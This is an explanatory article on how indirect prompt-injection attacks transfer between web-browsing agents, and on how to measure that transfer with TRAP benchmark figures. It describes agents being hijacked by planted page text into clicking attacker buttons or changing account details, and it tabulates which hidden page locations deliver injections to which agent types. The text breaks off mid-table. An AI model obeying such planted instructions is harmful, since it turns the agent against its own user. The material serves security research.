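# Transfer of prompt-injection attacks between web-browsing agents

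## Web agents, page representations and prompt injection

A web agent is a language model that operates a web browser for a user. The user types a request, and the model reads pages, clicks, types and scrolls until it has met the request or reaches its step limit. OpenAI's Operator, Anthropic's computer-use tool and agents built on the open-source library Browser Use all work this way. Strangers write much of what these agents read, and they can plant text or images meant for the agent rather than human visitors, such as an instruction to open another site or change the email address on the user's account. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

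An injection that hijacks one agent may have no effect on another, because agents differ in their model, in the form in which the model receives a page, and in the software that connects the model to the browser. An attack transfers when an injection made for one agent also works on a different one.

### The observation-action loop

A user might ask a web agent to "upvote the post about bicycle repair on this forum." The agent's software loads the forum's front page and sends the model the request and a description of the page. The model returns a single action, a click on the post's title. The browser performs the click, and the post opens. The software then sends the model the new page and a record of the steps so far, and the model returns a click on the Upvote button. The next observation shows that the vote has registered, and the model returns a "stop" action. Longer tasks work the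 same way but take more turns.

Koh, Lo and colleagues (2024) formalize this loop in *VisualWebArena*, a much-reused set of self-hosted test websites. At step t, the browser is in state s_t, and the agent receives an observation o_t that shows only part of that state. The agent issues an action a_t, which produces a new state s_{t+1} and a new observation o_{t+1}. The possible actions are click, hover, type, press a key, scroll, manage tabs, open an address, go back or forward, and stop.

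*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study that attacks agents running on the VisualWebArena software, defines an agent as the combination of the model, its prompts, the observation interface, the available actions and the number of steps allowed. It attributes its results to that whole configuration rather than to the model alone, which is sensible because a change in any of the five could decide whether an attack works. The software around the model (prompts, page processing, memory, tools and the way it carries out actions) is called the agent framework.

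### One button in six forms

A page representation is the form in which a web page reaches the model. The table below shows the Upvote button from the example in six representations. The accessibility-tree line comes from a printout of a test forum in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). The other entries are invented to match it. The element list follows Browser Use's format, as reproduced in *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark of office tasks in Salesforce.

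| Page representation | The button as the model receives it | How the agent names its click target |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Upvote | Usually it has no way to; some text browsers number the links |
| Raw HTML | `<button type="submit" class="vote">Upvote</button>` | Code that selects the element |
| Indexed element list | `[14] <button Upvote/>` | Element index: click 14 |
| Accessibility tree | `[238] button 'Upvote'` | Element index: click 238 |
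| Screenshot | The pixels of a small labelled box | Screen coordinates: click (412, 306) |
| Hybrid | The pixels, plus `[14] <button Upvote/>` | Usually the element index |

Plain text is a page's content with the markup removed. It is enough for summarising but gives the model nothing to click on. *LoWAgent* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, solves this with a text-based browser that fetches a page's HTML without rendering it and numbers the links and forms so that the model can select one with a command such as "click 7". Raw HTML keeps everything, including attributes, scripts and comments that human visitors don't see, but it is very long.

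An indexed element list includes only the parts of a page a user can operate, each on its own numbered line. Browsers build the accessibility tree for screen readers and similar software. It lists the roles, names and states of page elements. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) describes it as a subset of the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's full internal tree of the page, containing only elements that matter for presenting the content.

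A screenshot is an image of the rendered page. Hybrid agents get both the screenshot and some of the page's text. In one variant, the software draws a numbered box around every clickable element in the screenshot, and the model selects an element by giving its number. Koh and colleagues adapted this variant from a technique called Set-of-Marks.

The right-hand column of the table matters as much as the middle one. When an agent outputs "click 14", its software works out where to click. In *EntWorld* (2026), for example, the software matches the element's number to stored page coordinates and clicks there. An agent that sees only a screenshot has to locate the element itself, and can miss. Some agents write code instead of naming an action. *DSAgentBench* (2026), which tests data-science work on a desktop, accepts either code or named actions from agents that see only the screen.

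In 2024 Koh and colleagues preferred element numbers because many leading models had not been explicitly trained to point at pixels. That reason has weakened, but more for some models than for others. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,910 small interface tasks, changing only what the model saw and how it named its targets. GPT-5 mini completed 83.1% of the tasks with an accessibility tree and 48.9% with screenshots and coordinates. The stronger GPT-5.4 did slightly better with screenshots and coordinates (83.8%) than with the tree (81.5%). The experiment included no attackers, but an agent that cannot reliably click a button will have the same trouble when it follows an attacker's instructions.

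Agents can conveniently be sorted into text-only, screenshot-only and hybrid, but the literature uses other labels, and uses them inconsistently. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses "computer-use agent" for an agent that sees only screenshots and "browser-use agent" for a hybrid. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two terms to distinguish agents that control the whole computer from agents that control only a browser, regardless of how they read pages. The "AX-tree" setting of Guan and colleagues includes a screenshot, so it is also a hybrid.

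Two agents that both read "the accessibility tree" may receive different text. *Region4Web* (2026) shows in full only the regions of the tree that it classifies as relevant to the task. Kolluri and colleagues substitute placeholders for everything written by forum users. An injection in a forum comment would appear in an ordinary tree, but it might be missing from Region4Web's version and would be missing from Kolluri and colleagues' version unless the agent asked to see it.

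### Indirect prompt injection and the usual attacker

In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker. In an indirect one, the user is innocent, and the hostile instruction is in material that the system reads while working for that user. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with an early demonstration of indirect injection in 2023. It describes the problem as a mismatch of authority, because a webpage's author is entitled to decide what the page contains but not what the reader's agent does next.

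The weakness is architectural. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that many applications put the developer's instructions and other people's data into a single natural-language text, with no reliable way to keep the two apart. A web agent has the same weakness and can also act on what it reads.

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) criticised existing tests for either using unrealistic scenarios or giving the attacker too much power. Somebody who controls a shop's whole checkout page, for example, can collect card numbers without any help from an AI. In *WASP*, the attacker is an ordinary user of a code-hosting site or a forum, who can open an issue or write a post but cannot alter the layout, create pop-ups or edit anyone else's words. This has become the usual model, in which the attacker controls part of a page but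 not the user's request or the language model.

Attackers still differ considerably in what they know. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the website and the user's task and can place a pop-up, for example through an advertising slot. *LoginTrap* (2026) assumes an attacker who controls entire cloned pages but knows nothing about the task, the framework or the model. The second attacker is more relevant to transfer, because someone who cannot query the target has to prepare the attack on another agent and rely on it working on the target too.

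Many studies assume that the website's owner is trustworthy, and *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) argues that owners have little incentive to attack their own users. However, when Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, they found that site operators had placed 80.6% of the confirmed injections, while comments and similar user contributions accounted for 1.8%. Most of the injections were aimed at crawlers and scrapers, often to protect content, so they provide little evidence about who would try to rob an agent's user. They do show that injections today are not typically written by malicious commenters like those in the benchmarks.

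Some success rates also mix direct and indirect attacks. Huang and colleagues report an overall attack success rate (ASR, the share of attacked runs that meet a study's success criterion) of 15.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. But that agent clicked the injected page element in only 1.9% of runs with a page-based attack, while attacks appended to the user's request succeeded 32.9% of the time. Most of the successes must therefore come from attacks that require editing the user's request, which the usual attacker cannot do.

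### Three things called transfer

An injection can transfer to a different model, page representation or framework. Zhang and colleagues tested transfer between models, keeping the page representation and framework fixed. They refined attack pages against one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and then showed the same pages to two other models with the same kind of interface and the same defences.

An attack can also transfer to another page representation. Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 injected pages to 13 models, with each page in four forms, including plain text and HTML. The comparison is clean, but the models only had to summarise the pages, so it doesn't test how full agents act.

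An attack can also move to another framework while the model and the representation stay the same. Changing the framework can alter more than one might expect. Guan and colleagues gave every agent a budget of 20 steps, but a step in Browser Use can contain up to four actions, so agents on that framework could take up to 80 actions while the others could take 20. They therefore treat Browser Use as a reference point rather than a like-for-like comparison.

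Isolating the effect of the page representation is harder than isolating the effect of the model, because changing how an agent perceives a page tends to change how it clicks. A hybrid agent that loses its element list, for example, must also start estimating click coordinates, so removing the list changes two things even when the model and prompts are held fixed.

Most published comparisons vary more than the page representation. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, found that injections succeeded in 25% of runs on average across six models. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) rebuilt the same categories of attack and measured a 0% success rate. It used newer models, different websites and its own test software, and it rightly does not claim to refute the earlier result. Comparisons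 within a single study can have the same problem. Cao and colleagues report deception rates of up to 51% for computer-use agents and up to 100% for browser-use agents, but the two groups differ in system privileges and software, so the gap does not measure the effect of page representation.

### Delivery, compliance, execution

When an injection fails on a new agent, it fails at some particular point. It has to enter the model's input (delivery). The model has to decide to follow it (compliance). The agent then has to carry the action through (execution). Each event requires the one before it, so the chain rule of probability gives

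P(success) = P(delivery) × P(compliance given delivery) × P(execution given compliance).

*LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, has a notation that makes the boundary between delivery and compliance precise. Delivery depends on Γ, the software function that turns everything the agent has gathered into the model's input. Compliance depends on Π, which turns that input into a proposed action. A new page representation changes Γ, but it can also affect compliance, even though the model is the same, because it changes how an injection appears in the input. For instance, the surrounding markup may or may not reveal that the text was hidden from human readers.

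Some invented numbers show why the decomposition is worth the trouble.

| | Delivery | Compliance given delivery | Execution given compliance | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (text-only) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Agent B (screenshot-only) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.18 |

In 100 attacked runs, agent A reads the injection 100 times, obeys it 20 times and completes the attacker's task 18 times. Agent B sees the injection 30 times, obeys it 24 times and also completes the task 18 times. Both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 18%, but B's is low because it usually doesn't see the injection, while A's is low because it usually doesn't obey it. Reporting only ASR would hide this difference. If the attacker moved the injection to a spot that always appears in B's screenshot and nothing else changed, B's ASR would rise to 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%, and A's would stay at 18%.

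An agent's failure to carry out an attack is just as fragile a protection. In *WASP*, attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often could not complete the attacker's goal, which the paper calls "security by incompetence". A more capable model would remove that protection even if it were no more likely to follow injected instructions.

Several studies already measure part of this chain under other names. Cao and colleagues count separately how often an agent attempts the malicious task and how often it completes it. Dividing completions by attempts estimates execution given compliance. Huang and colleagues record both clicks on the injected element and the final state of the website. In their tests, agents clicked on pop-ups in 52.4% of runs and achieved the attacker's objective in 17.1%. These figures do not separate delivery from compliance, because the attempt and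 click rates are shares of all runs, including any in which the injection never reached the model. Where every model has the same observation interface, as in Huang and colleagues' study, a large difference in click rate (74.6% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for GPT-6.1 Sol) most likely reflects compliance. A similar difference between a text-only agent and a screenshot-only agent would not support that inference.

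The later boundary can also be unclear. An agent that begins a malicious task but does not finish it may have chosen to stop or may have lost track of what it was doing, and Korgul and colleagues point out that the two are hard to tell apart. They avoid the problem by counting a single click on the injected button or link as success. This is reasonable, but an agent can hardly fail to carry out a single click, so their success rates are not comparable with those from studies that count an attack as successful only when the attacker's whole goal is achieved.

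Finally, an injection counts as delivered if it is in the model's input, even if the task gives the model no reason to attend to it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) notes that one WASP user task, posting a fixed comment on an issue, can be done without reading the issue description that holds the injection. The paper therefore rewrote the task so that the right comment depends on the description. For a text-only agent that receives the whole page, the injection was already in the input, so the change can only affect compliance. A screenshot-only agent might have to scroll down to find the description, in which case the change would raise delivery.

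## How transfer is measured

The two invented agents in the last table both had an ASR of 18%, but that figure doesn't show whether the same 18 injections worked on both. To measure transfer, a researcher needs the outcome of each injection on each agent. Korgul and colleagues collected these outcomes for six models in their benchmark, TRAP. TRAP is worth examining in detail because its design is clean and the paper's main finding about transfer largely restates its success rates.

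### TRAP: 630 cases and six models

TRAP has 18 user tasks, three on each of six cloned websites (Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork). In one task, the user wants the new deadline from an email, and in another, a list of complaints about cold pizza from a restaurant's reviews. The 35 injection templates combine seven principles of human persuasion, such as authority and social proof, with five techniques for manipulating language models, such as text that imitates the model's own reasoning steps. Pairing every task with every template gives 630 cases.

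Each injection sits in a field that an ordinary user of the site could edit, such as an event's address or a review, and contains either a button or a link to the attacker's site. A single click on the button or link counts as success. All six models ran in the same framework, with a limit of 35 steps, and read pages as accessibility trees (a small side experiment added screenshots). Attacks succeeded in 948 of 3,780 runs, an average rate of 25%.

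| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Cases with a click, of 630 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 80 | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 104 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 128 | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 171 | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 192 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 273 | 43% |

The paper gives the counts for GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek, and the counts for the other three models follow from its percentages. All six models date from 2025, so their success rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the calculation of transfer is the same for any model.

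TRAP tests every model on the same fixed pool of injections, none of which were written for GPT-5 or DeepSeek. The researchers assigned the labels "source" and "target" afterwards. They start from the injections that succeeded against one model and call that model the source.

### Five measures

GPT-5 clicked in 80 cases and DeepSeek in 273, and 71 cases belong to both groups. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

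| | DeepSeek-R1 clicked | DeepSeek-R1 did not click | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 clicked | 71 | 9 | 80 |
| GPT-5 did not click | 202 | 348 | 550 |
| Total | 273 | 357 | 630 |

Four of the usual measures come straight out of these numbers.

| Measure | Calculation | Question | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR of DeepSeek-R1 | 273 / 630 | How often does an injection from this pool work on DeepSeek? | 43.3% |
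| Transfer rate, GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1 | 71 / 80 | If an injection worked on GPT-5, how often does it also work on DeepSeek? | 88.8% |
| Lift | 88.8% / 43.3% | How many times DeepSeek's ordinary ASR is that? | 2.0 |
| Odds ratio | (71 × 348) / (9 × 202) | How strongly do successes on the two models go together? | 13.6 |

The fifth is the source-target matrix, which gives the transfer rate for every pair of agents, with sources in the rows and targets in the columns. It shows which source an attacker should use against each target. The diagonal, where source and target are the same agent, should hold the rerun rate (how often an injection that worked once works again), but TRAP's matrix leaves it blank.

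Research on image classifiers has long used the transfer rate, under the name "fooling rate". *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes it as the most popular metric in that field. The rate depends on how success is defined. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to break its own rules) in which one method got 392 tries at each request and the other got one. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Similarly, if an injection counts as successful on the source after any number of attempts but gets only one attempt on the target, the transfer rate can be low even between identical agents.

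Scoring errors can also create false differences. Chouldechova and colleagues show that an automated judge that is 80% accurate on each of two systems can report success rates of 60% and 46% when the true rate is 50% for both, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. TRAP avoids both problems because it ran each model once per case and scored attacks by clicks, which don't need a judge.

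Lift equals 1 when success on the source carries no information about the target. The odds ratio also equals 1 in that case, but it compares odds. When an injection worked on GPT-5, the odds that it also worked on DeepSeek were 71 to 9, and otherwise they were 202 to 348. This gives an odds ratio of 13.6, which does not mean that DeepSeek was 13.6 times as likely to click. Both measures stay the same when the source and target are swapped, so neither can show that attacks transfer better in one direction than the other.

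Transfer measures with similar names can be calculated differently. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define the "transfer ratio" for jailbreaks as the ASR on the target divided by the ASR on the source. This ratio suits prompts written against the source, but on a fixed pool like TRAP's it gives no information about how many of the same attacks succeed on both. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) instead divides the transferred attack's success rate by that of an attack made directly on the target, which measures how much an attacker loses by not having access to the target. Lift divides by the target's ASR across the whole pool, including attacks that failed on the source.

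Counting how often two agents have the same outcome would not work, because most injections fail. By the formula in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, two agents that each resist 95% of injections will have the same outcome 90.5% of the time even if they fail independently. Cohen's kappa and related measures, such as the one in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), subtract this expected agreement. They still count injections that fail against both agents as agreement, and these are of less interest to an attacker.

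### Why the asymmetry proves little

Korgul and colleagues found that injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with only 39.1% for injections that worked on DeepSeek. They conclude that injections that work on more robust agents tend to transfer better, and that an attacker can develop injections against the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones.

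However, the difference between the two directions has to be there. Write S_A and S_B for the numbers of successes on models A and B, and J for the number of injections that worked on both. Then

transfer rate from A to B = J / S_A

transfer rate from B to A = J / S_B

Dividing the first by the second, J cancels:

(A to B) / (B to A) = S_B / S_A = ASR_B / ASR_A

The last step holds because both models faced the same number of cases. **On a fixed pool, the ratio of the two transfer rates is always the ratio of the two ASRs.** For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, 88.8% divided by 26.0% and 273 divided by 80 are both 3.4. The ratio would still be 3.4 if the models had shared only one success instead of 71. The asymmetry therefore adds no information beyond the ASRs, which already show that DeepSeek clicked more often than GPT-5.

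Transfer rates can be misleading because any agent that few attacks succeed against will look like a good source of general attacks, whatever the reason the others fail. Llama 4 Maverick completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks, so its low attack success rate (ASR) may be due more to incompetence than to resistance to manipulation. Yet the injections that worked on it transferred to the other models 70.4% of the time on average, slightly more often than those that worked on Claude (68.9%).

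*How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, 2023) describes a related problem in measuring transfer between image classifiers. An attacker has to distort an image heavily to fool a robust classifier, and heavy distortion will fool any weaker one. The high transfer rate then reflects the amount of distortion and doesn't show that the robust classifier is the right source. The paper proposes a score that accounts for the amount of distortion and is meant to be independent of the target's robustness. Written injections have no comparable quantity to hold constant, so lift and the odds ratio are cruder corrections.

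The claim about robust models is better supported by comparing different sources against the same target. Claude fell for 90.0% of the injections that had worked on GPT-5 but only 39.2% of those that had worked on DeepSeek. Claude's ASR is the same in both comparisons, so it cannot explain the gap. But Claude fell for only 128 injections in total, so its rate on DeepSeek's 273 could not have exceeded 47%. The GPT-5 set was also much more selective, with only 80 injections. A fair test would take the same number of injections from each source, such as the 80 that work most reliably over repeated runs, and try both sets on a third model.

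TRAP's single runs don't allow injections to be ranked by strength. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) collected ten responses from each of 20 models to each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts. They found that the stronger a prompt was on the source model (its average score over the ten responses), the more likely it was to succeed on the target. So when few injections succeed on a source, those few may transfer well just because they are the strongest. This makes no difference to an attacker, but it would mean that injections selected on GPT-5 work widely because they are strong, and that injections selected equally strictly on a weaker model might transfer as well.

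### The overlap that remains

The overlap is informative even if the asymmetry is not. If successes on GPT-5 and DeepSeek were unrelated, we would expect about 35 joint successes (80 × 273 / 630), but there were 71. The next table repeats the calculation for each target, with GPT-5 as the source.

| Target | Joint successes | Expected if unrelated | Transfer rate | Lift | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
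| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 72 | 16 | 90.0% | 4.4 | 79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71 | 35 | 88.8% | 2.0 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65 | 22 | 81.2% | 3.0 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63 | 24 | 78.8% | 2.6 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59 | 13 | 73.8% | 4.5 | 32 |

Llama has the lowest transfer rate in the table but the highest lift. It clicked in 74% of the cases where the attack had worked on GPT-5 and in only 8% of the rest, so success on GPT-5 strongly predicted success on Llama. DeepSeek has the second-highest transfer rate but the lowest lift, because it clicked often whether or not the attack had worked on GPT-5.

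Lift is also limited, because it cannot exceed 1 divided by the larger of the two ASRs. This ceiling is 6.1 for GPT-5 and Llama but only 2.3 for any pair that includes DeepSeek, so a lift of 2.0 for such a pair is close to the maximum. The odds ratio has no such ceiling, and DeepSeek's is slightly higher than Gemini's even though its lift is lower. However, the odds ratio is unstable when a cell of the table is small. Claude's odds ratio of 79 depends on just eight injections that worked on GPT-5 but not on Claude. With twelve such injections and the same ASRs, it would have been 46.

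Korgul and colleagues also describe the injections that broke GPT-5 as an approximate subset of those that broke weaker models. This description holds despite the objection to the asymmetry, since 74% to 90% of the injections that broke GPT-5 also worked on each of the other models, far more than chance would give.

### Easy tasks and buttons

The same injections can succeed against two agents because both are vulnerable to the same wording, or because some tasks make any wording work. For example, agents A and B might each face the same 100 injections on an easy task and on a hard one.

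| | A's successes | B's successes | Joint successes | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 60 | 80 | 48 | 48 |
| Hard task | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Both together | 70 | 90 | 49 | 31.5 |

Within each task, an injection's success on A does not predict its success on B. Combining the tasks still gives a lift of 49 / 31.5, or about 1.6, entirely because of the difference between the tasks.

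TRAP's tasks do differ in this way. On two of them, one in the calendar and one on the restaurant site, the standard injections succeeded in only 3.3% and 6.7% of runs across the six models, against 25% for the whole benchmark. (The paper introduces these as its two most vulnerable prompts, which its own average contradicts.)

Buttons are probably an even larger source of shared success. Of the 80 injections that worked on GPT-5, 77 used a button and three used a link. For DeepSeek, 191 used a button and 82 used a link. To check that this was not just a matter of which tasks had buttons, Korgul and colleagues tested 35 injections as both buttons and links on the same email task. Claude clicked 46% of the buttons and 6% of the links, and two other models had similar gaps.

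The published numbers allow a rough correction. TRAP assigned buttons and links alternately, so this estimate assumes that each form had half of the cases, 315. If successes on GPT-5 and DeepSeek were unrelated within each form, the expected overlap would be 77 × 191 / 315 for buttons plus 3 × 82 / 315 for links, or about 47, compared with 35 when the two forms are pooled. The lift then falls from 2.0 to 1.5, and for GPT-5 and Llama it falls from 4.5 to 3.1. By this estimate, buttons explain a good part of the overlap but not all of it.

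Stratifying by task would take this further. This means making a two-by-two table of the 35 injections for each of the 18 tasks, calculating the expected overlap within each table, and adding up the 18 results. A total close to 71 would suggest that the apparent transfer between GPT-5 and DeepSeek is mostly due to easy tasks, while a total well below 71 would suggest that the same wordings work on both models. Tasks that have both buttons and links would need a further split. The calculation requires each model's result on each case, which summary tables don't provide.

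Research on chat models gives good reason to expect a large effect. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) used a statistical model to estimate each prompt's difficulty separately from each language model's vulnerability. A prompt one standard deviation easier than average had nearly seven times the odds of success of an average prompt. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which studies wrong answers that models share, uses a baseline pooled over all questions only as a negative control, because it ignores differences between questions. TRAP's overall lift relies on this kind of pooled baseline.

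Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, removed these effects from data with a structure much like TRAP's. They built 150 small language models and tested them on jailbreak prompts, 1,212 of which put one of 300 harmful requests into one of 91 templates. For each model, they estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both, leaving the effect of particular pairings of template and request. Before the subtraction, the correlation in vulnerabilities was 0.210 higher between models that shared a pretraining run (the long first stage of training) than between models from separate runs on the same data. Afterwards, it was 0.525 higher, because differences in template strength and request difficulty had made models from separate runs look more alike than they were.

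An attacker who plans to target restaurant reviews can use the plain transfer rate, because an easy task helps as much as clever wording. Testing whether two models share a weakness, or whether an injection will still work on an untested task, requires the stratified figure, which removes the effect of the task.

### Pools made only of past successes

TRAP ran every injection on every model, including the many injections that failed on all of them. A common shortcut that needs fewer runs is to keep only attacks that have already worked on at least one model. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, replaying 2,679 successful attacks from a public competition on all the competing models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ASR was 8.5% in the competition and 45% in the replay. They point out that a rise is expected, since every attack in the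 pool had worked at least once. The replay also ran each attack on the model it had originally succeeded against.

A pool that keeps only injections that worked on at least one of two agents can distort the relation between them. Suppose 1,000 injections run on agents A and B, each agent falls for 100 of them, and the two sets of successes are unrelated. About ten injections will work on both agents, and about 810 will work on neither. Discarding those 810 leaves about 190, and every one of these that failed on A worked on B, so the agents' vulnerabilities appear negatively correlated.

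| | All 1,000 injections | The 190 past successes |
|---|---|---|
| ASR of B | 10% | 53% |
| Transfer rate, A to B | 10% | 10% |
| Lift | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The transfer rate doesn't change, because it depends only on the injections that worked on A, all of which remain in the reduced pool. B's ASR is inflated more than fivefold. Lift is now badly wrong, because injections that work on A appear unusually unlikely to work on B when there is no relation between the two. This happens because the reduced pool includes an injection that failed on A only if it worked on B.

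A researcher with only a pool of selected attacks can report transfer rates, but needs the target's attack success rate (ASR) on the original, unselected pool to calculate lift. Competitions don't provide that ASR because participants write different attacks for different models and copy what works.

### Injections that fail on their own source

Agents' behavior varies from one run to the next. Korgul and colleagues ran their full set only once, but they ran a sample of 120 cases three times, and the attack success rates differed by less than 3%. Even when the overall rate is stable, individual cases can change in opposite directions. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked an injected link in one run and dismissed it as a distraction in the next.

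This matters because the injections that "worked on the source" will include some that were merely lucky. Suppose a pool contains 100 strong injections and 400 weak ones, with these chances of success:

| | Number | Chance on agent A | Chance on agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong injections | 100 | 80% | 48% |
| Weak injections | 400 | 5% | 3% |

In a first run on agent A, 80 strong and 20 weak injections succeed. A researcher tries these 100 on agent B, and about 39 work, a transfer rate of 39%. When the researcher runs the same 100 on A again, only about 65 work. The 39% should therefore be compared with the 65% that a perfect copy of A would get, not with 100%.

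The usual correction is to divide by the rerun rate:

corrected transfer = transfer rate / rerun rate on the source = 39% / 65% = 60%

The rerun must exclude the run used to select the injections, because including it would count that run's lucky successes again. In the competition data of Dziemian and colleagues, rerun rates for the Claude and GPT models were at least 50%, but many attacks failed when rerun on the model they had come from. An uncorrected transfer rate of 50% could therefore mean anything from moderate to nearly complete transfer.

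Chang and colleagues apply the same idea to their small chat models. They collected 20 responses to each prompt, used half of them to pick the 10% of prompts that broke a model most often, and used the other half to measure how often those prompts broke it. Then they divided a second model's rate on these prompts by the first model's. The result was 0.994 when the two shared a pretraining run and 0.931 when they came from separate runs on the same data. An uncorrected measure of the same models gives lower figures. Of the prompts that broke one model at least nine times in ten, 75.0% did the same to a model from the same run and 60.9% to a model from a separate one. Because even near-identical models reach only 75.0% on this measure, the 60.9% is a smaller shortfall than it appears.

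The invented example shows the correction's main limitation. B has the same weak points as A but is a bit harder to hijack everywhere. Over the whole pool, A's ASR is 20% and B's is 12%, so B's is 60% of A's, which is exactly the corrected transfer rate. That rate measures how vulnerable B is relative to A, but doesn't show that their weak points are identical. Lift does show this, because it is the same from A to B (39 / 12 = 3.25) as from A to its own rerun (65 / 20 = 3.25).

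The corrected transfer rate can also overstate transfer. If every injection works 5% of the time on A and 50% of the time on B, the corrected rate is 1,000%, even though success on A doesn't help predict which injections will work on B. Lift would correctly be 1. When the rerun rate is as low as 5%, a few chance successes or failures in the reruns can also halve or double the corrected rate. In that case, the rerun rate is the more useful result because it shows that the injections never worked reliably on the source agent.

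## Which parts of a web page reach which agent

Whether an injection reaches an agent depends on which representation of the page the agent receives, because frameworks capture each representation at a different point between the server and the screen. An injection hidden where one agent will read it may therefore not reach another.

### From server response to pixels

According to MDN's guide *Populating the page*, the browser requests a page, the server replies with response headers (short fields about the reply, such as its file type) and the page's HTML, and the browser parses the HTML into the DOM. The DOM includes comments and the `<head>`, which holds the title and other information about the page, but it does not include the response headers.

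The browser builds and updates the accessibility tree alongside the DOM. The tree leaves out comments, scripts, decorative markup and nearly all of the `<head>`, so it is much shorter than the HTML. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a labelled text box that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the tree.

To draw the page, the browser combines the DOM with the page's style rules into a render tree, which leaves out the `<head>` and every element styled `display: none`. The browser then works out where each remaining element goes and paints it. Text inside a photo first appears at this point, because the DOM contains only the address of the image file.

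A screenshot usually shows only the viewport, the part of the page currently in the browser window. BrowserGym, an open-source framework used in much web-agent research, supplies a viewport screenshot with the page's DOM and accessibility tree, as *WorkArena* (2024) describes. According to *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024), the framework barely alters the DOM and the tree, and leaves filtering to each agent's own code.

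### Ten places on a product page

The table is based on a hypothetical shop page for a kettle, with a different harmless code word in each of ten places. It shows which words would appear in each representation of the page. "Depends" means that frameworks differ.

| Carrier | Plain text | Raw HTML | Element list | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom response header | No | No | No | No | No |
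| HTML comment | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Page description in a `<meta>` tag | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Accessible label on the Buy button | No | Yes | Depends | Yes | No |
| Alt text of the kettle photo | Depends | Yes | Depends | Yes | No |
| Paragraph styled `display: none` | Depends | Yes | No | No | No |
| Very pale text near the top | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes |
| Text at the bottom of the page | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | After scrolling |
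| Lettering inside the kettle photo | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Customer review near the top | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes |

A hybrid agent receives everything in both the screenshot column and the column for its text representation. Adding a second representation therefore gives an attacker more ways to deliver an injection without removing any.

The header reaches none of these agents, but it would reach an agent whose framework passed on the server's entire response, as Khodayari and colleagues did in one condition of their summarising test.

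Raw HTML has the most "yes" entries, although many frameworks clean it before passing it to the agent. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows the same page in three forms. The HTML version still contains a `<meta>` tag and the title, while the accessibility-tree version starts at the first heading.

If a framework extracts plain text by stripping the tags from the HTML, the text will include a paragraph hidden by the page's styles, because those styles are never applied. The paragraph is left out when the framework gets the displayed text from the browser instead.

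The element list is the only representation that can omit the visible review. Users can't click or fill in a review, so it appears only if the framework also includes the text around buttons, links and form fields. The list can also contain text that people don't see. Browser Use's default attributes include alt text, accessible labels and placeholder text, according to a copy of its source code hosted by Glama, a directory of AI tools. Attacks such as AdvAgent, which puts its text in hidden attributes, depend on the framework keeping those attributes.

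An agent that reads the accessibility tree, like one that reads screenshots, may have to scroll to find text at the bottom of a page. *WebArena* (2023), a set of self-hosted test websites, has an option that limits every representation of a page, including the accessibility tree, to the viewport.

### Hidden text in the accessibility tree

"Hidden" can refer to several techniques that affect the accessibility tree differently. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, sets out the rules in its working draft *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026). The next table compares each technique's effect under these rules with what a screenshot would show.

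| Technique | In the accessibility tree | In a screenshot |
|---|---|---|
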